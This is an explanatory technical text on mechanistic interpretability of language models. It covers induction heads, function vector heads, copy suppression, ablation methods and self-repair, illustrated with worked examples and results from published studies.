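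## Finding out what an attention head does: induction heads

Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons. Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 heads, so an auditor can score every one for a suspected function instead of using a regression to pick a few. Induction heads are the best-known heads found this way. Researchers understand the simplest ones well but still disagree about how much they matter.

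### How an induction head continues a pattern

Take the tokens "Zara plays chess . Zara". An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "plays", because "plays" followed "Zara" the first time. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token into the stream. The vector at "plays" now also records that "Zara" came before it.
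2. At the second "Zara", the induction head computes a query that matches any key recording "Zara" as the preceding token. The key at "plays" matches.
3. The value at "plays" carries the identity of that token, and the head's output raises the model's score for "plays" as the next token.

A head computes attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each match score and dividing each result by their total. If "plays" has a match score of 5 and each of the other four tokens has 0, "plays" gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. Nearly everything the head writes then comes from "plays".

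Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found induction heads in every model they trained with at least two layers, but never in a standard one-layer model. This is because a match score depends only on the two tokens' vectors, and in a one-layer model no earlier head has written anything about "Zara" into the vector at "plays".

Some models reach the same result differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence that an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Zara", and that the induction head then attends to the position after it.

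Even in tiny models, the three steps do not fully explain what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested them in two-layer models without MLP blocks, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis's group replaced a head's real attention weights with the weights that the theory predicts, and compared the damage with that of ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the predicted weights recovered 99% of the performance lost to ablation. For the induction head, they recovered about 65%, and another 10% when the rule also covered matches of two tokens in a row, which left about a quarter of that head's contribution unexplained.

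### Scoring every head

Tracing the mechanism through the weights is hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. It must do two things:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to.

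The prefix-matching score is an average attention weight. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a sequence of *N* random tokens followed by a second copy of itself:

score = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), for *i* from *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. In the sequence A B C A B C, *N* is 3. If the head gives the first B a weight of 0.9 when it processes the second A, and the first C a weight of 0.7 when it processes the second B, its score is 0.8. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a random head would score about 0.011, and the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

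The tokens are random because ordinary text would also give high scores to heads that just attend to words likely to come next. As with the drawn curves, an auditor still has to check the head on real data.

A head can also score high on one measure and low on the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends from a word in one language to the corresponding place in an earlier translation. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers have to process its output further. An auditor who required a high copying score would have excluded this head.

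Small changes to the test sequence matter too. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem redundant. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. Head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) scored 0.7 when only one token matched, but head 5.1 scored below 0.3 for one token and above 0.7 for two or more. The researchers then took real passages in which several tokens matched and changed one token so that only the last still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. An alarm on head 5.1 would miss most repetitions that start from a single matching token.

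Which heads score highest also depends on the kind of data. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. Of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech, only 25 were also in the top 50 on text. Ablating only the other 25 reduced the model's ability to learn from spoken examples about as much as ablating all 50. An auditor who scored this model only on text would have missed those 25 heads.

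### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier text in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is the model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In trained models the difference was about 0.4, so the probability of the right token was typically about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

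"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies 34 models and gives six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The table shows the paper's rating of each argument. The small models have one to six layers, and the large ones have up to 13 billion parameters.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
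| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

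For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something, the ablations are strong evidence in both kinds of small model.

The first argument is based on a sudden change early in training. The token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "The Dursleys" when it reappeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". But anything else that formed in the same period would show the same correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that large models can contain other combinations of heads, which might appear at the same time and account for more of the improvement.

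For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that each key mixed the current token's key with the previous token's, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise lacked in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This shows that induction is enough to produce the improvement in a small model, but it reveals less about a large model, which might achieve it by other means.

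The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for the large models, where running them would have taken much more compute.

Two details of the method could mislead an auditor who copies it. Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, but an increase can occur even when the model gets worse. For example, if the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.4 and 2.9, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5 although the model is worse at both positions. The main ablations also left the attention weights of later heads unchanged. A previous-token head works by influencing those weights, so these ablations would make it look unimportant even though the induction head depends on it.

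### Ablating induction heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy, or how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. In one task, the model had to label a letter sequence "Foo" if two letters alternated (X H X H) and "Bar" otherwise (Z E W F). Another task used "Foo" for sequences like V D D D. In a third, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

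They ranked heads by prefix matching alone and fixed the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2) at their average output. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In a narrower intervention, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

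| Task and model | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Alternating letters, InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| Repeated last letter, Llama | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Repeated last letter, InternLM2 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 87.1 |
| Word categories, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
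| Word categories, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

Ablating 1% of heads lowered performance by at most 31.6 points in Llama, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 32%, and by at most 18.2 points in InternLM2. Llama did the word task almost perfectly without its top 1% of heads but fell to 69.4% without its top 3%, so the function was spread over more than ten heads.

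Blocking attention did about as much damage as removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads matter because of their induction pattern. That is reasonable, but in the letter tasks the block mainly stopped the heads from attending to the labels of earlier examples, which would also have impaired any other function that requires attending to those labels.

They also tested ordinary language tasks and measured how much accuracy the examples added. On a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The exception in Llama was hate speech detection, where the induction heads were not clearly more important than random ones.

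### Function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", the heads' combined output is a vector that represents "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model produce opposites even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

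To score a head, the researchers average its output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with this average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If the probability of "slow" as the opposite of "fast" rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the head scores 0.02 on that prompt.

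Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the function vector score and the induction score. Seven of the 12 models had none, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top function vector heads had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, but less than when they ablated function vector heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did no more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

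To see why leaving some heads in place matters, suppose that heads P and Q both have high induction scores and Q also has a high function vector score. Removing both lowers accuracy by 20 points, while removing P alone lowers it by one. Someone who only removed both might credit induction with an effect that came from Q's other function. But the results would look the same if P and Q did the same thing and either one was enough for the task.

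By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from earlier ones: the measure, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models. They consider the measure most important. It accounts for much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference, but not for the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Model size does not explain that second conflict either, because Crosbie and Shutova used Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models.

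The correlation is a better candidate, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude heads with high function vector scores from their ablation. Removing those heads may account for part of the 31.6-point drop they found.

The tasks also differ. Nothing in a model's training could have taught it that X H X H is a "Foo", so it has to take the label from the examples, which is close to what induction does. A model already knows many opposites, so the examples only have to indicate that opposites are wanted, and a function vector is well suited to that. The difference in tasks can't explain everything, because ablating induction heads also reduced the benefit of examples in ordinary language tasks with familiar labels. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while sparing the top function vector heads would help to settle this, but neither study did so.

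Yin and Steinhardt also scored the two groups of heads in different ways. They scored function vector heads by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads by their attention to random tokens. It is therefore not very surprising that function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, even though the tasks used for scoring and testing were different. An auditor who wants to find heads that affect a behaviour should rank them by their effect on that behaviour rather than by an attention pattern that seems relevant to it.

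Later work supports the idea that the two kinds of head have different functions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. The damage from ablating induction heads kept growing at later positions in the text, while the damage from ablating function vector heads mostly levelled off. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so a head's importance in one architecture may not carry over to another.

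Neither label guarantees that heads with the same name do the same thing. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the demonstrated task, and "cancellers", which work against it. The best induction head also may not be the most important part of its layer. *Reading Without a Reader* ablated the top induction head in each of its eight models and found that this damaged copying about as much as ablating the MLP block in the same layer, or less. In Pythia-70m, the score fell by 1.41 after ablating the head and by 2.16 after ablating the MLP block. These results support the claim that the head contributes to copying, but not that copying is localized in it.

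### A head that changed its function during training

Head 8.17 of Pythia 6.9B had a high induction score early in training. Its induction score later fell while its function vector score rose, and by the end of training it was a function vector head. In the seven Pythia models, whose developers had saved copies at intervals during training, Yin and Steinhardt found many heads that changed this way and none that changed in the other direction. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000.

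One explanation is that learning induction helps the head learn something more useful for few-shot tasks, after which it stops doing induction. Another is that the head still does induction but has also learned other functions, and its induction score fell only because its attention now serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because function vector heads with low induction scores are important too. This shows that a function vector head doesn't need to do induction, but it doesn't show that head 8.17 has stopped doing it.

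Either way, an auditor who labelled head 8.17 early in training would have been wrong about its main function later. A head's label applies only to the saved copy of the model on which the head was scored, so the auditor has to score the head again on any later copy.

### Copy suppression, the most complete account of one head

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the scores of words instead of raising them. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and reduces the model's score for that word, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the head's main function across the full range of the model's training text. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that favoured the wrong answer and had named them differently for each task. Copy suppression explains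 these findings with a single rule.

The researchers first sampled from the 5% of predictions on real text that the head improved most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They then examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the model is about to predict a token, the head's strongest match is with that token in 95.7% of cases. The 95.7% figure comes from an idealized calculation that doesn't fully reflect how the head operates on real text.

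Finally, they measured how much of the head the rule explains by deleting everything else. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of it that lowered those tokens' own scores. Everything else they replaced with averages. They compared the result with an ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − *D*(reduced head) / *D*(ablated head)

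*D* is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For example, if ablating the head gives a divergence of 0.100 and reducing the head to the rule gives 0.023, the rule explains 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head influenced most.

Few claims about a unit are this well supported, because the test covers ordinary text and would have exposed a large second function. Still, 23% of the head's direct effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues cannot say exactly when the head will suppress a word or how strongly. An auditor would have to find this out to set a threshold for an alarm. Heads like this also complicate ablation. If an auditor removes the component that wrongly predicts "love", head 10.7 has nothing left to suppress, so the output changes less than the component's contribution would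 suggest.

### Heads with several functions

Head 10.7 may be unusual. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the help of sparse autoencoders. They trained one for each layer on the combined outputs of its heads, before the final transformation. Each latent's direction then consists of one segment per head, and the length of a segment indicates how much of the latent comes from that head:

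share of head *k* = length of segment *k* / sum of the lengths of all segments

If a latent's segments have lengths of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the first head's share is 75%. For each head, one of the researchers looked at the ten latents with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

They checked one case without an autoencoder, by ablating heads. The latents of head 10.2 had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. Ablating it damaged both tasks more than ablating any other head in the same layer.

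The 90% is a rough estimate that depends on one person's judgement of ten latents per head. It could be too low, since ten latents may not include a rarer function, or too high, since latents that look unrelated may be instances of one general rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a possible example of such a rule in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older commercial model from Anthropic. An earlier study had identified one of the model's heads as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded in dialogues and in sentiment classification, and the researchers' best guess is that it always retrieves whatever content the model has marked as relevant. They could not state this precisely enough to test it on every example.

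Another head in the same model clearly has several functions. Luger and colleagues knew it as a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends between the parts of a long word, and between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours accounted for most of its activity in ordinary text. The description "years" was slightly too broad, because when the researchers substituted different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

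Induction heads in this model also do more than copy literally. When a line of verse ends with "gleam", one head attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" because it matches the vowel sound instead of the word. Others match antonyms, words in different languages, or kinship terms. The usual induction score misses these matches because it counts only identical tokens.

A head with several functions may be less of a problem for an auditor than a polysemantic neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone doesn't show which cause made it active, whereas a head can write a different vector for each function. An auditor who records only the largest attention weight loses this information. An auditor who knows which direction belongs to which function might be able to separate the functions by monitoring a particular direction in the head's output.

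Controlled tests can also make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in a given country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. It looked like a detector of things that don't belong, but in ordinary text many of its strongest activations did not fit that description. In one, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head had followed a similar rule in this example, but the words it attended to were not enough to reveal it.

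## Testing whether a behaviour depends on one unit

A unit can respond reliably to something even though removing the unit would not change the model's behaviour. In 2018, two groups of researchers tested how often this happens in image classifiers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones a network needs most. They measured selectivity as

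selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. In their network for classifying handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In their classifier of small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The team also trained 200 networks of identical design. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units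 better than the five that did worst. If the same is true of language models, better models will have fewer units that an auditor can single out.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. Their classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class had the same number of test images, so a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

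For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit lowered accuracy more on the worst-hit class, but less overall. With only 200 test images per class, the largest drop among 365 classes will be partly due to chance. But the worst-hit classes lost less in the same test on random mixtures of units, where chance should matter just as much.

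The two results are compatible. An auditor should measure damage to each class separately, as Zhou and colleagues did, because a rare behaviour hardly affects average performance. Even by this measure, most classes did not depend on a single unit. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the ten most important lowered it by more than 40. When the researchers trained the layer with dropout, which switches off random units during training, removing any one unit did much less damage to any class.

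Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn a selective unit, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes testing this by penalizing selectivity during training. That question matters little to someone auditing a finished model, for whom redundancy, like the "redundant voting" that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama, is much more important.

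### Zero, mean and resample ablation, and steering

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 9 when a model reads a true statement and 7 when it reads a false one. If an auditor sets the neuron to zero to remove its information about truth, later layers receive something like an extreme version of the signal for a false statement, whatever the statement was, because zero is far below 7. Setting the neuron to 8 would remove the difference between true and false without this side effect.

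In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average activity, because later parts of a model may rely on that average as a constant and because setting units to zero gave noisy results. Morcos and colleagues, however, found that setting units in their image classifiers to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that these units' outputs pass through a ReLU and may often be zero. If a unit is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

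Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set, the inputs used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. If they had averaged over those sentences, a head that signals "a name has been repeated" would have kept its signal, because that signal is the same in every sentence. So they averaged over similar sentences with three different names, and computed a separate average for each sentence template so that the ablation would preserve information about grammar.

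Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on another input. This at least sets the unit to a value it really takes, but the result depends on which input the auditor picks.

Steering sets a unit to a chosen value, or multiplies its activity by a chosen factor, to see whether the behaviour follows.

| Intervention | New activity | What a clear effect supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
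| Zero ablation | 0 | The behaviour depends on the unit not being at 0 | The unit may never normally be near 0 |
| Mean ablation | Average over a reference set | The behaviour depends on something that varies across the set | Information common to the whole set survives |
| Resample ablation | Value on another input | The behaviour depends on a difference between the two inputs | The effect varies with the choice of input |
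| Steering | A value the auditor chooses | The unit can push the behaviour | It may do so only at values that never occur naturally |

All four can support the claim that a unit affects a behaviour, but none can show that the behaviour is localized to that unit without tests on other units. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is even harder to interpret.

### Three heads that GPT-2 can do without

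GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and four others then steer later heads' attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The researchers measured success by the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effect on it.

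Other heads had compensated for the loss. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the margin after the ablation and named them backup name movers. Four closely resemble the regular name movers, while the rest normally do something different, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout during training made the model able to work with parts missing. That would fit what Zhou and colleagues saw in their image classifier, but nobody has tested it in this circuit.

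Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backups compensated. Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. An auditor who judged the name movers by ablation alone would greatly underestimate what they do in the intact model.

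The usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it, does not reveal this problem. When Wang and colleagues did this, the full circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the margin. A simpler circuit without backups did about equally well, because the backups are not needed as long as the name movers are present.

They therefore used a stricter test of completeness than the one described earlier for neurons, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Suppose two identical routes each produce the right answer, and an auditor has found only the first. With that route removed, the auditor's circuit can no longer answer, but the whole model still answers correctly through the second. The 26-head circuit passed this test for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads with the same function. But a search for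 the worst case showed that even this unusually thorough study had missed something, because removing some sets of heads produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

The researchers could still use this account to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, so that both names appeared twice before the model answered. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause.

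### Finding backups by removing the main units first

A toy model shows why backups are hard to find. Let *p* be the main unit, *b* its backup and *n* an irrelevant unit, all with an activity of 1, and let the output be

*y* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

| Units set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| *p* | 1 |
| *b* | 1 |
| *n* | 1 |
| *p* and *n* | 1 |
| *p* and *b* | 0 |

Ablating any one of the three units has no effect, so all three look irrelevant. Gradients don't distinguish *b* from *n* either, because the gradient with respect to *b* is 1 − *p* = 0 and *n* isn't in the formula. Their effects on the output differ only when *p* is ablated.

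Gong and colleagues prove that a model can contain a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit with the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect. Any score computed from these three quantities would rate the two units equally. The proof doesn't establish that real backups are completely dormant, and the eight backups in GPT-2 were already contributing 0.57 before anyone ablated the name movers.

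Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate unit *u* twice, first in the intact model and then with a set S of main units removed:

score(*u*) = (size of *u*'s ablation effect with S removed) − (size of *u*'s ablation effect with S present)

The method measures the size of an effect by recording how much the ablation changes the score of every possible next token. It takes the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averages over the test text. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, with a probability of 0.5 each. If ablating a head in the intact model lowers the score for "Mary" by 0.2 and leaves the score for "John" unchanged, the variance is 0.01. If ablating the same head after S is removed lowers the score for "Mary" by 2 and again leaves "John" unchanged, the variance is 1. The head's conditional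 score is the difference between the two variances, 0.99. A head whose ablation has the same size of effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

A backup may respond only when two or three particular units are missing, but the method does not require testing each combination of units separately. With three units in S, the backup could interact with seven combinations (three single units, three pairs and the full set). Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the token scores is exactly the sum of all seven interactions.

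They set the name movers aside and tested whether the score could identify the eight known backups among the remaining 141 heads.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best method using only the model without name movers | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

This advantage is partly due to how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups, which was by looking for heads with a large effect after the ablation. Directly comparing each head's contribution to the right name before and after the ablation did even better, with an AUROC of 0.971, but it requires knowing the right and wrong answers in advance, which conditional co-ablation does not.

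Two further tests are more convincing. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depths and equally disruptive to remove. This gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The researchers also removed the name movers while freezing the eight highest-scoring heads, and the margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

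The evidence from other cases is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measurement of compensation in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method found useful additional heads in eight other models, but in three of them, taking the model's next-best induction heads worked as well or better.

An auditor must also already know the main units, and the method needs two runs of the model per candidate. That is easy for 141 heads, but testing the nearly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take over 900,000 runs on each batch of text, so the auditor would have to start from a shortlist.

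### Why a model seems to repair itself

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and they disagree about its cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it on ordinary text instead of a single task. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, and compared it with the drop in that score when they ablated the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

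The researchers found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several models. The repair was rarely complete and varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Induction heads may be an exception. The researchers had the impression that these heads are not repaired, but did not test this systematically.

Some of the repair requires no other unit to respond. Before the model computes its scores, layer normalization divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, then

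change in score = (*r* − 1) × original score + *r* × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and *r* = 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. Zero ablation changes the length most, so they advise auditors to avoid it or keep the divisor fixed. Gong and colleagues kept it fixed in one test of the name movers. The known backups kept about 80% of their increase, and the AUROC rose to 0.983, so rescaling does not produce these backups.

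Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally counteract an earlier head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and one of these neurons subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. If the auditor removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head described in the previous section, works in a similar way. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

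Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that seem to compensate for a removed unit were already active and opposing it, and that ablation only weakens the signal they were opposing. A single ablation can't show whether a unit switches on or responds in proportion to the signal, so they varied the signal's strength in steps.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly affect the verdict. If a core neuron has an activity of *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its opposite, setting it to a value *v* amounts to a dose of

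λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*), where *m* = (*a* + *a*′) / 2

For the neuron with activities of 9 and 7, the midpoint *m* is 8. On the true statement, the normal value of 9 gives a dose of +1, the midpoint gives 0, and 7 gives −1, which is a full reversal. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 8 / (−2) = −8 on the true statement and +8 on the false one, where it exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

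Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. If a pair's activities are 8.1 and 7.9 and the overall average is 8.5, the dose is 2 × (−0.5) / (−0.2) = 5. Ahmad and colleagues saw mean ablation produce doses as large as 5.1. When resample ablation is applied to a true statement, a value from another true statement leaves the dose near +1, while a value from a false statement moves it to about −1. An auditor who averages many such draws therefore mixes cases of almost no change with cases of full reversal.

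The researchers then measured how much each later component supports the verdict at each dose. They gave the component the activity it would have on the opposite statement and recorded how much the margin between "true" and "false" fell. For doses from −1 to +1, they describe this contribution as a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an own contribution of −0.33 and a γ of −0.73 on true statements. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. An auditor who compared only the intact and removed states would see a rise of 0.73 and might think a backup had switched on.

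Of the 81 components tested, most of them MLP neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ in the rest of the model. They fitted the lines to measurements at three doses, then tested them at two doses in between. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better, so the response is gradual but not exactly linear.

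Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2's name-completion circuit. The intervention could affect ten heads, and seven of them fitted the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the five backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

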